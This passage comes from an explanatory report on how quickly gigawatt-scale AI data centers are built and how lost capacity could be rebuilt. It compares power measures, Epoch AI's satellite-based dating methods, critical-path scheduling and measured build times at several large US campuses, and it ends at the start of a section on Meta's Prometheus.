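# How fast gigawatt-scale AI data centers have been built, and how fast lost capacity could be rebuilt

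## What counts as a gigawatt AI data center, and when it counts as built

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest can use more than a gigawatt (GW) of electricity. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about what a large nuclear reactor produces, and would supply around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute, keeps a public database of the biggest sites, with estimates of their size and of when each part came into use.

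Facilities on this scale are new. In mid-2024, the leading data centers had the computing capacity of about 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of nearly 1.5 million. Colossus 2 belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. xAI reportedly built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the sites then in its database had taken, or were forecast to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt. The range partly reflects real differences in speed, and partly that people measure different amounts of power between different dates.

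Build time affects resilience because an owner that loses a training site and has no spare capacity elsewhere must wait until a replacement is running. If a gigawatt data center takes fifteen months to build, the loss lasts about fifteen months, or less if the owner can reuse land, power connections or chips that survived.

### What stands on the campus

Grid power arrives at a substation, a yard of transformers that lowers the voltage and feeds the buildings. Many campuses also have their own gas turbines, which may run the site before the grid connection is ready. Rows of diesel generators beside the halls provide backup if the main supply fails, but they could hardly replace it for long. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, gigawatt-scale diesel generators might reach a US Clean Air Act pollution threshold of 100 tons a year within a few hours of running.

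Inside the halls, the chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that doesn't run AI. Packing the chips this tightly lets them exchange data quickly, and network equipment links the racks. The cloud company Oracle and the AI developer OpenAI use the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where each of eight buildings holds about 50,000 chips, enough to fill about 700 NVL72 racks.

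Nearly all the electricity becomes heat. A liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the hall. Outdoors, the heat is usually removed by an evaporative cooling tower, which lets some of the water evaporate, or by an air-cooled chiller, which works like a refrigerator, with fans that blow air over its coils, and loses far less water. Both kinds of equipment cover a lot of ground and are easy to see in satellite images. Amazon's standard buildings are an exception because they use outside air directly and have no obvious fans or towers.

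### One site, several power figures

*IT power* is the electricity available to the computers: the servers, the network and the data storage. *Facility power* adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI gives a typical ratio of about 1.3 between the two. The Abilene campus, at an estimated 824 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, therefore has

824 MW × 1.3 = 1,071 MW

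of facility power. One writer can call it a 0.8 GW site and another a 1.1 GW site, and both are right. In the other direction, a campus with exactly 1 GW of facility power has 1,000 ÷ 1.3, or about 769 MW, for its computers.

The ratio of facility power to IT power, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), varies with the owner and the climate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses peak PUE, with defaults of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The Epoch AI database lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power for two finished buildings at Abilene, a ratio of 1.4. On that basis, the whole campus comes to 1.15 GW, which fits the rounded 1.2 GW in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). At another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer plans 1.4 GW of IT power, and Epoch estimates about 2 GW of facility power because closed-loop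 cooling in a hot climate takes more electricity.

SpaceX used an even narrower measure in its filing for a stock market listing, where it gave the first cluster at Colossus 2 as roughly 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the AI servers alone and adds 14 percent for networking and other equipment, for a total of 239 MW of IT power. At the default ratio of 1.4, the facility figure would be about 335 MW, so legitimate figures for the same cluster can differ by 60 percent.

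These figures are all capacities. Actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance. Announcements also tend to mix current and planned capacity. Amazon's campus for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power now and 1,925 MW planned for 2028. In January 2026, Musk announced a gigawatt at Colossus 2 when satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

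Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity, which is what an owner would want back after a loss. The usual unit of computing capacity here is the H100-equivalent, a site's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of one H100 (about 2 × 10^15 operations per second). Abilene has a fifth less IT power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity, because the two use different chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 MW of IT power for that xAI site, whereas the first cluster at xAI's Colossus 2, with newer chips, had 278,000 on 239 MW. An owner that replaced old hardware with new could therefore regain its former computing capacity well before it regained its former power capacity.

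### Where the clock starts and stops

A company usually decides to build, acquires land, designs the campus and applies for permits before any visible work begins. A stated build time may start at any of these points. It may end when the first rack arrives, when the first training job runs, when one building is in full use, when the campus reaches 1 GW, or when the last building opens.

In an invented example, a company decides to build a campus in month 0, buys the land in month 6 and starts clearing it in month 12. The first racks arrive in month 22, and one hall runs a training job in month 24. The first building is full in month 27, the campus passes 1 GW of facility power in month 36, and the last building opens in month 48. The table gives the build time in months for each choice of start and finish.

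| Clock starts at | First racks | First training job | First building full | 1 GW | Full campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 22 | 24 | 27 | 36 | 48 |
| Land purchase | 16 | 18 | 21 | 30 | 42 |
| Construction start | 10 | 12 | 15 | 24 | 36 |

The company could advertise a twelve-month build by counting from the start of construction, when land clearing begins, to the first training job. The build takes 24 months if counted from the decision to build to the first training job, or from land clearing to a gigawatt of capacity. Counted from the decision to the completion of the last building, it takes four years.

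Reports on real campuses differ in the same way. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) counts from September 2024 at New Carlisle and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts from land clearing in February 2024 and reports the same seven buildings running in June 2025, sixteen months later. The news article also described the campus as fully operational in October 2025, when most of its 30 planned buildings were still to come.

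The time to replace lost capacity naturally runs from the decision to rebuild until the owner has as much usable computing as before, which is far more than a single hall running a job. Measured construction times leave out the search for land, the design and most of the permitting, so they understate the wait for an owner starting from nothing. They are closer to the full wait for an owner that already has a site with permits and a power supply.

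### How Epoch AI dates a campus it cannot enter

Epoch AI records three milestones: the start of visible land clearing or construction, first operation, and the earliest date at which facility power reaches 1 GW. The start is the easiest to see. Low-resolution images, which can show cleared ground, are available roughly every three days, though clouds can obscure them. Local permits sometimes help confirm the start date.

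First operation is harder to date because the computers are indoors. Analysts look for the finished roof and by default add 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing at that point, they delay the estimated date until it appears. For two later buildings at New Carlisle, Epoch AI added the usual five months to the assumed roof date, then another four because the surrounding equipment was incomplete and the buildings still needed commissioning, the testing before normal use.

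The 150-day rule is a reasonable default, but it limits what one can learn from the dates. The June 2025 date for New Carlisle's first seven buildings is based on their roofs having been complete for more than five months, so using that interval as evidence that fitting out a hall takes five months would be circular. The date does have some outside support. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running there, and Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, which draws on the firm's own satellite analysis, also dates completion of the first 500 MW to June.

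Permits and company statements fill some of the gaps. An air-quality permit lists a site's backup generators and their output, which often matches the site's peak load but increasingly falls short of it at the largest AI campuses. Building filings give expected completion dates, which can slip. Some companies call a site "operational" once it draws power, others once a computing cluster comes online. A developer's delivery date may only mark the handover of a building to its tenant.

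To date the gigawatt, analysts also need to know how much power each building can use. When they know the number and type of chips they multiply by the power each one needs, which is the more reliable method. Usually they lack that information and count cooling equipment instead. They identify the type of unit in a satellite image, count its fans, and estimate its capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then they calculate:

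IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights, so dividing by the cooling overhead leaves the computers' share. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers of two fans each, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in a permit for the building converts to about 212 MW.

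A site's true cooling capacity could in theory be twice Epoch AI's estimate or half of it, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but errors in practice have been smaller. Epoch AI has a known cooling capacity for only two sites, and its model came very close at both. Where its analysts had some other reference figure, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it, though they had tuned the model partly on those same data. They expect 80 percent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, an implausible figure that they later corrected. The model does not work at all on Amazon's standard buildings.

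An error in a campus's estimated power also causes an error in the estimated date it reaches a gigawatt. Suppose a campus adds 100 MW a month and its modeled power today is 1,000 MW. If that estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, the campus has 714 MW and will need about three more months to reach a gigawatt.

Counting fans requires satellite images with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or finer, which are available only occasionally. The Abilene record lists five high-resolution images. Estimated capacity therefore rises in jumps, and a site may already be at 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch AI first records it as past 1 GW. For New Carlisle, Cleanview dates the crossing of 1 GW to March 2026, and Epoch's current power figures imply the same month with a ratio of 1.2. The agreement is encouraging, but both trackers use satellite images and could share some errors.

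Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips in a data center, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites their argument and accepts that no satellite can see a chip indoors. It still defends the method for following construction and making broad estimates of capacity, pointing to company announcements that did not match activity on the ground. Its author had also worked on Epoch's database, so the defense is not independent.

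The method can misdate when a building starts operating, as it did at Abilene. Epoch AI reported on April 17, 2026 that four of the eight buildings there were operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at the site, which fits the IT power of two buildings. Stewart and Cottier, who wrote the Epoch AI report, then cut the figure to 0.3 GW. The other two buildings had looked complete from outside in a March image, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two already in use. Epoch AI now estimates that they began operating on May 23. That date may still be too early, since Cleanview, citing a press release from the developer, Crusoe, listed them as offline in June.

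## The steps of an ordinary build and why they take eighteen to thirty-six months

An ordinary data center project has used up a good part of its schedule by the time a satellite image shows cleared ground. According to McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs*, 12 to 36 months can pass between a request for services and the start of construction. The building contractor Southland Industries lists the usual order of work as site selection, design, permits and utilities, procurement, construction and fit-out, testing, and commissioning. In practice, these steps overlap. The law firm King & Spalding notes that under some contracts, including those that give one company both design and construction, crews can start certain work before the design is final.

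### Before the ground is cleared

A developer first needs site control, meaning a purchase, lease or option that gives it the right to build. The largest campuses need more than four million square feet of land (about 92 acres), according to McKinsey, preferably near a high-voltage line and a water supply. Finding the site, designing the campus and getting permits take up most of the time before construction, and all that work can be wasted if there is no spare power nearby.

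The data center needs local planning and building approval, plus an air permit for its generators. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* reports that unclear federal guidance on the Clean Air Act has led some states to regulate data centers much like major polluters. New power plants and transmission lines face more obstacles. A project that needs federal approval also needs an environmental review, which took around 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI. Transmission lines typically take about ten years. Holdouts among 1,700 landowners had stalled one line between Kansas and Indiana for over a decade. A campus on private land beside an existing line can avoid much of this, but it can still face local opposition. Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) reports that such opposition now threatens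 even projects backed by big technology companies.

Interconnection, the process of getting a grid connection, is usually the slowest step. The utility studies how the new load would affect the network, agrees terms with the developer, and builds any lines and substations needed. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026), whose first author works at the engineering firm Black & Veatch, allows 4 to 5 years. The World Economic Forum (2026) gives 4 to 10 years in many regions, and *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) gives 5 to 8 years for large loads that need major grid reinforcement.

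Some of the most quoted figures on grid-connection waits describe power plants rather than data centers. Quartz (2026), citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that projects completed between 2018 and 2024 had spent more than four years in the queue, about double the wait in the early 2000s. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses similar data as a stand-in for data centers and estimates a wait of 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state.

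Part of the delay is administrative. Ghosh and colleagues blame low entry requirements, which let speculative projects crowd the queue, and technical rules that differ between utilities. They expect no significant improvement for two or three years. The International Energy Agency reports that several jurisdictions have temporarily banned new data centers while they work through the backlog. Its *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that grid constraints could delay around 20 percent of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

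These waits are longer than most of the build times Epoch AI found, which ranged from 1 to 3.6 years between the start of construction and reaching a gigawatt. Both sets of figures can be right if developers request power well before they clear land, pick sites that already have power, or generate their own.

### From foundations to running computers

Next, crews clear and grade the land, install drainage and pour foundations. Bad weather and poor ground can delay this work. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that at one Meta site in 2025, the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing. Meta used tents there, so a permanent building would presumably take longer to reach the same point.

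The shell is the building's structure and roof. JLARC, the audit body of the Virginia legislature, reports that a data center building usually takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at peak. Epoch AI allows five months by default between a finished roof and first operation, which leaves roughly 7 to 13 months for preparing the ground and building the shell. This estimate is crude because JLARC was describing typical Virginia data centers, not AI campuses. Labor is the main constraint at this stage. McKinsey warns of shortages in the skilled trades and of high turnover, which harms quality and causes delays.

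Meanwhile, the site needs a substation, switchgear (the equipment that routes power and isolates faults), batteries and backup generators. McKinsey estimates that a gigawatt campus of the usual design would need up to 290 diesel generators. Ghosh and colleagues give lead times of 3 to 12 months for substation steel and 4 to 6 months for medium-voltage breakers, but 12 to 57 months for high-voltage breakers.

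Waits for transformers depend heavily on their size. *Mind the gap*, a Wood Mackenzie analysis by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, put average waits in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear. For the biggest transformers, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the boom. Ghosh and colleagues allow 36 to 52 months for a main substation transformer. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits of over 12 months for most units and over 24 for the largest, with a lot of new factory capacity due in 2026. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University still expect supply to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, according to *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). The lead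 researcher, Yury Dvorkin, says data center developers can pay a premium for speed, so a rich buyer may wait less than the average.

Crews install cooling equipment alongside the electrical gear, and JLARC's 12 to 18 months would normally include this work. It is hard to choose a cooling system early enough to order it but late enough to know which chips it must cool. McKinsey says liquid-cooled plates can handle racks of 60 to 120 kilowatts, while the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the power density of AI servers will quadruple between 2025 and 2027. Changing chips late can therefore force a redesign.

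Fitting out the finished shell takes most of the five months Epoch AI allows. The chips must arrive in time, and buying tens of thousands of them takes very roughly half a year. Meta waited six months for a 10,000-chip expansion of an earlier cluster. Orders could now take longer because high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, is in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least through the end of 2027.

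Commissioning comes last, so a fault found at this stage delays a building that is otherwise finished. Engineers test the power supply, the backup systems and the cooling, then run the computers under load. AI makes this harder than at an ordinary data center because the load can repeatedly swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. McKinsey notes that each extra layer of backup also makes commissioning more complex.

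### Where the usual figure comes from

The range of eighteen to thirty-six months seems to come from several rules of thumb rather than a single source, and many of them are from companies that sell to the industry. Opendock's *Data Center Construction Timeline* (2026), a logistics vendor's guide, gives 18 to 24 months from planning to deployment for most hyperscale projects, which are built for the largest cloud and AI companies. OpenSpace, which sells software for monitoring construction, gives 12 to 24 months for construction alone. The power-equipment company Giga Energy writes that three years "isn't uncommon" for hyperscale projects and blames slow procurement by traditional vendors. Giga Energy sells a faster alternative, so it has a reason to make the ordinary build look slow.

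| Source | Months | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLARC | 12–18 | Start of construction | One finished building |
| OpenSpace | 12–24 | Start of construction | Hyperscale build, in phases |
| Opendock | 18–24 | Planning | Deployment |
| World Economic Forum | 24–36 | Planning | Finished data center |
| McKinsey | 12–36 | Request for services | Start of construction |

McKinsey's range differs from the others. Taken literally, it covers a period that ends where JLARC's begins, and adding the two gives 2 to 4.5 years from the request to a single finished building. But McKinsey also writes that better construction could cut 10 to 20 percent from the period its range covers, so it may have meant to include the building work.

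Going from planning to a first working building takes roughly eighteen to thirty-six months, as long as the power arrives on schedule. The World Economic Forum's estimate of two to three years leaves out the grid connection, which the Forum lists separately at four to ten years.

Epoch AI's lead-time estimates vary with the size of the investment. They cover the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, including the time to buy or build anything the company needs in between.

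| What the company must do | Investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

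A gigawatt site belongs in the fourth row. Bye roughly estimates that the facility costs $10 billion and the chips another $20 billion. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the build time, though it says the true figure could be half that.

SynMax's satellite data suggest that size matters less than this once construction has begun. The company tracked 138 US projects due to open in 2025, which made up 82 percent of that year's new capacity, and found that large campuses often finished as fast as smaller sites or faster. The median time from first structure to opening was five months shorter than in older planning models. SynMax sells such forecasts, and its result applies only to projects that break ground. Nearly 600 projects were once scheduled to open in 2026, but by April SynMax expected about 200 to do so. SynMax's result is compatible with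 Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI also counts the time needed for planning and for any power plant the site needs, and those stages are the most likely to take longer at larger sites.

### The longest chain sets the date

Several of these steps can run at the same time, so adding up their durations would exaggerate the total. What matters is the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest. In simplified form,

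T = max(S, P, C) + F

where T is the total time to first operation, S is the time until the site and shell are ready, P is the time until power arrives, C is the time until the chips arrive, and F is the fit-out and commissioning that must follow.

Suppose that a developer starts all three chains in the same month. The shell takes 14 months, power takes 24, the chips take 10, and the final work takes 5. The first building opens after

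max(14, 24, 10) + 5 = 29 months.

If the builder finishes the shell six months sooner, the total is max(8, 24, 10) + 5, which is still 29 months. The owner would have paid for a faster shell that sits empty until power arrives. Getting power six months sooner would bring the opening forward to month 23. Getting it twelve months sooner would save only ten months, because the 14-month shell would then be the longest chain, and a faster shell would start to help.

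Real schedules are a little more flexible. If three of the five final months of work need only the shell and the chips, crews can do that work while they wait for power. The building then opens in month 26, and finishing the shell sooner still would not move that date.

Newkirk and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a gas power plant. They assume that a simple plant takes 40 months to construct, that the turbine takes 36 months to arrive, and that 30 percent of the construction work, or 12 months, cannot start until it does. The plant therefore takes 36 + 12 = 48 months. Under these assumptions, cutting the turbine delivery time below 28 months would not finish the plant any sooner, because construction alone takes 40 months.

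*From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that developers end up with finished buildings and no electricity. At the rental price that Newkirk and colleagues use, $2.40 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle means about $175 million a month in lost rental revenue. This is why developers will pay well above the grid price for power that comes sooner, including from on-site turbines.

### Why a campus opens in stages

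The formula gives the date of the first building. A gigawatt campus has many buildings, and the owner has little reason to leave the first idle until the last is ready. Staggering the work also spreads out the demand for labor, because crews can move from one building to the next. By JLARC's figure, eight buildings reaching peak construction at the same time would need about 12,000 workers. Epoch AI adds that developers may want to learn from the early buildings before they commit to the later ones, which limits how much they can do in parallel.

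Power arrives in blocks too. Ghosh and colleagues propose opening a campus at about month 24, powered by gas turbines and batteries with no grid connection. By about month 36, crews have installed and tested the main transformer and high-voltage breaker. Grid power follows between months 48 and 60. The developer can then retire some turbines, which frees electrical circuits for more buildings, and keep the rest for emergencies. These dates come from an engineering proposal rather than an actual campus, but they show that a campus could open two to three years before it gets grid power. A single transformer in the design carries about 300 MW at its basic rating, so a gigawatt would take three or four.

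Utilities can also stage the grid connection. *Flexibility-Aware Framework* estimates that a large load could get its first power within 1 to 1.5 years if grid planners chose the site and its operator agreed to limits on its power draw, which would then rise in steps. Even when all its power is available, a data center fills with servers gradually, according to the IEA.

The time to a gigawatt therefore depends on the first opening and on the pace afterward. If each building uses the same amount of power and they open at regular intervals,

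time to a gigawatt = time to first operation + (n − 1) × d

where n is the number of buildings needed and d is the number of months between openings. With 150 MW buildings, a gigawatt takes seven. If the first opens in month 18 and another follows every three months, the campus passes a gigawatt in month 36. Opening the first building six months sooner, at the same pace, would bring the gigawatt forward to month 30. Halving the interval instead would bring it forward to month 27, with the first building still opening in month 18.

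## Measured build times at the largest campuses in the United States, China and the Gulf

Five large American campuses have been open long enough to show how long their first buildings took and, at most of them, how quickly others followed. Amazon's New Carlisle, OpenAI's Abilene, Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta are the four largest by IT power in Epoch AI's *Data centers* after Colossus 2. The other campus, a second Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has one building running so far.

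The table counts months from the first visible land clearing, and its power figures are cumulative. The dates come from Epoch AI's records of New Carlisle and Abilene, and from its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Prometheus*. "Observed" means a company statement or imagery from around that time supports the date. "Estimated" means Epoch AI inferred the date from the pace of earlier construction or a rule of thumb. "Projected" dates are still to come.

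| Campus and start | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Date | Months from start | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Feb 2024 | 1–7 | 398 | Jun 2025 | 16 | Observed |
| | 1–11 | 626 | Dec 2025 | 22 | Observed |
| | 1–16 | 910 | Mar 2026 | 25 | Estimated |
| | 1–18 | 1,037 | Oct 2026 | 32 | Estimated |
| | 1–32 | 1,925 | Mar 2028 | 49 | Projected |
| Abilene, May 2024 | 1 | 103 | Sep 2025 | 16 | Observed |
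| | 1–2 | 206 | Dec 2025 | 19 | Observed |
| | 1–4 | 412 | May 2026 | 24 | Estimated |
| | 1–6 | 618 | Sep 2026 | 27 | Observed |
| | 1–8 | 824 | Nov 2026 | 29 | Estimated |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Apr 2023 | 1–2 | 321 | Oct 2025 | 30 | Observed |
| | 1–4 | 636 | Jun 2026 | 38 | Estimated |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, Jul 2023 | 1 | 369 | Apr 2026 | 33 | Observed |
| | 1–2 | 737 | Feb 2027 | 43 | Projected |
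| | 1–11 | 2,263 | May 2028 | 58 | Projected |
| Prometheus, Apr 2022 | 1 | 76 | Oct 2025 | 42 | Observed |
| | 1–6 | 368 | Jan 2026 | 45 | Observed |
| | 1–10 | 471 | Aug 2026 | 53 | Observed |
| | 1–12, 16–21 | 676 | Nov 2026 | 56 | Estimated |
| | 1–21 | 868 | Jul 2027 | 63 | Projected |
| | 1–27 | 1,022 | Jul 2028 | 75 | Projected |

New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power in month 25. The month is the same for any ratio of facility to IT power between 1.2 and 1.4. Abilene passed 1 GW in month 29 if its last two buildings opened when Epoch AI expected. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW to the customer, which is the latest firm figure for Abilene. At the site's ratio of 1.4, that is about 865 MW of facility power.

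The other three campuses are still short of a gigawatt. Prometheus should reach it between January and July 2027, in months 57 to 63, depending on the ratio. Wisconsin's second building would bring that site to a gigawatt at a ratio of 1.4, but only to 884 MW at 1.2. At the lower ratio, the site would reach a gigawatt with the next group of buildings, due by month 58. Fairwater Atlanta's four buildings total at most about 890 MW. Two more shells are under construction on the same campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

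### How quickly buildings followed the first

After each campus opened its first building, the average time between later openings ranged from less than a month at Prometheus to a projected ten months in Wisconsin. The power that each campus added per month varied far less.

| Campus | Period | Buildings added | Months per building | MW of IT power added per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Oct 2025–Nov 2026 | 17 | 0.8 | 44 |
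| New Carlisle | Jun 2025–Oct 2026 | 11 | 1.4 | 40 |
| Abilene | Sep 2025–Nov 2026 | 7 | 1.9 | 55 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Oct 2025–Jun 2026 | 2 | 4.0 | 39 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Apr 2026–Feb 2027 | 1 | 10 | 36 |

The buildings differ widely in size, so the number opened is a poor measure of how fast a campus is growing. The tents that Meta uses as data halls at Prometheus have about 26 MW of IT power each, compared with 57 MW for each of Amazon's buildings, 103 MW for each of Abilene's and 369 MW for the first Wisconsin building.

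The rates fall in a narrow range, 36 to 55 MW a month, but five campuses are too few to show a common limit set by crews, electrical equipment or chip deliveries. Every rate in the table also depends on at least one estimated or projected date. If the calculation stops at the last observed stage, Abilene's rate falls to 45 MW a month and Prometheus's to 37.

The averages also hide long pauses. New Carlisle added nine buildings in the nine months to March 2026, then only two in the next seven, because Amazon had barely started on the following group. Epoch AI expects that group of fourteen to be working in March 2028. It assumes that the foundations visible in May 2026 will take another 22 months to become working buildings, as the first sixteen did. But it also describes an image from June 3 as showing bare land with no foundations. If that description is right, the 2028 date is probably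 too early.

New Carlisle and Abilene started construction within four months of each other, and both took 16 months to open. Amazon built its first seven buildings at New Carlisle in parallel, while the developer Crusoe started with two at Abilene and staggered the rest. In month 16, New Carlisle had almost four times as much power as Abilene. By month 29 the gap had nearly closed, with 910 MW at New Carlisle and 824 MW at Abilene.

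An owner rebuilding lost capacity can also use whatever comes online before the full gigawatt is ready. Building in parallel brought New Carlisle to a gigawatt only four months sooner than Abilene, but gave it nearly twice as much cumulative IT power by month 29, at about 7,500 megawatt-months against 3,900. These totals multiply each stage's power by the time it lasted. In computing capacity, New Carlisle's advantage was only around 18 percent, because Abilene's chips were more efficient.

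### Why the first openings took 16 to 42 months

The five campuses started over a span of 25 months, yet their first buildings all opened between June 2025 and April 2026. The two that started last, New Carlisle and Abilene, opened first, which construction speed alone can't explain.

Chip availability is one likely reason. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 to Abilene in June 2025, and Fairwater Atlanta uses the same product. A hall designed for those racks could hardly have opened much earlier, no matter when the builders cleared the land. The older projects also changed hands, design or purpose along the way, so 30 or 40 months is a poor guide to how long construction itself has to take.

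An opposite bias makes measured build times too short, because among sites that broke ground recently, only the fast ones have opened. Meta cleared land for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024, six months after Abilene. The campus had nothing running when Globaia (2026) republished Epoch AI's dataset in September 2026, and Epoch AI projected its first phase for January 2028, after 36 months.

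#### Abilene and New Carlisle

Land clearing at Abilene began at the end of May 2024. According to Cleanview, Crusoe started putting up the first two buildings in September, with thousands of people working around the clock, and the first shell was complete in December. The first racks arrived in June 2025. The building reached full use in late September, 16 months after clearing began, and Cleanview had never measured a faster build. Groundwork took about three months, the shell about three, and power, cooling, computers and testing about nine.

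The site had a head start on power because a 200 MW substation had been there since 2022. Epoch AI judges that, after an expansion in 2024, it could supply the first two buildings. A separate 1 GW substation still looked unfinished in January 2026. The next two buildings are estimated to have opened nearly five months after the second. Limited power may have contributed to the gap, though an on-site gas plant looked complete by March.

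Both campuses repeat one building design, which makes it easier to overlap the work but does not guarantee a quick start elsewhere. Amazon began clearing land at Ridgeland, Mississippi, fifteen days after it did at New Carlisle, for buildings of the same estimated 57 MW. The first four were running by May 2026, after 27 months, according to data republished by Globaia. That date rests on a satellite image, so they might have opened a little earlier. But one of the four had only just received its roof in October 2025, and adding the usual five months for fit-out still gives about two years, compared with 16 months at New Carlisle.

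Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas uses the same style of building as Abilene. Land clearing began in May 2025, and a state filing gave September 2026 as the completion date for the first building, which would have matched Abilene's 16 months. After looking at the site in April, Epoch AI expected the building to take 19 months.

#### Microsoft's two Fairwater sites

Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites took 30 and 33 months to open, about twice as long as New Carlisle and Abilene. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes how the company has linked its two sites with a dedicated network so that it can train models across both.

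Part of the difference in Atlanta comes from the start and end dates used. The data center developer QTS built the site, and Microsoft is a tenant on a larger campus in Fayetteville. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reports that Microsoft was the first tenant there to begin operating, in October 2025. The land clearing in April 2023 therefore marks the start of QTS's project, possibly well before anyone had settled on the Fairwater design. That design also pairs its buildings, and Epoch AI dates both from October, although it thought Building 1 looked ready sooner.

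The second pair of buildings opened about eight months later, in June 2026. That date is an estimate because Epoch AI's last high-resolution image is from mid-May, when crews still seemed to be commissioning Building 4. The building already had most of its roof when the first pair opened, and all its mechanical equipment appeared to be in place by February. Going from a nearly finished roof to a working building took at least seven months, longer than the five Epoch AI normally allows.

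The Wisconsin site was also slow to finish. From above, the cooling equipment and generators for Building 1 looked complete in September 2025, month 26 of the build. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced in April 2026 that the site was going live, but The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted that Microsoft had not said whether any workloads were running. The company did not confirm that the building was operational until June 23 (Oladimeji, 2026, *Microsoft’s First Data Center at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin Campus Now Operational*). Measured to that date, the build took 35 months, compared with 33 months to Nadella's announcement.

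Microsoft also paused construction on parts of the Wisconsin site, according to a Wisconsin Public Radio report linked in the dataset republished by Globaia. It is unclear how much time this added. In March 2025 a company spokesperson called the first phase "fully on track", so the pause may not have delayed Building 1 at all.

Changes of plan have affected the later buildings. Microsoft first took over 315 acres once meant for the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and later won approval to use another 1,000. In early 2026 it received approval for 15 more buildings, according to The Energy Mag. By May, crews had regraded the land northwest of the first two buildings to suit a new layout of nine. Epoch AI measures build time from this regrading, nearly three years after land was first cleared, and assumes construction will take two years.

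Grid capacity does not look like the main obstacle in Wisconsin. MISO, the regional grid operator, had been planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant in 2026, roughly three times what the one working building needs at full load.

#### Prometheus

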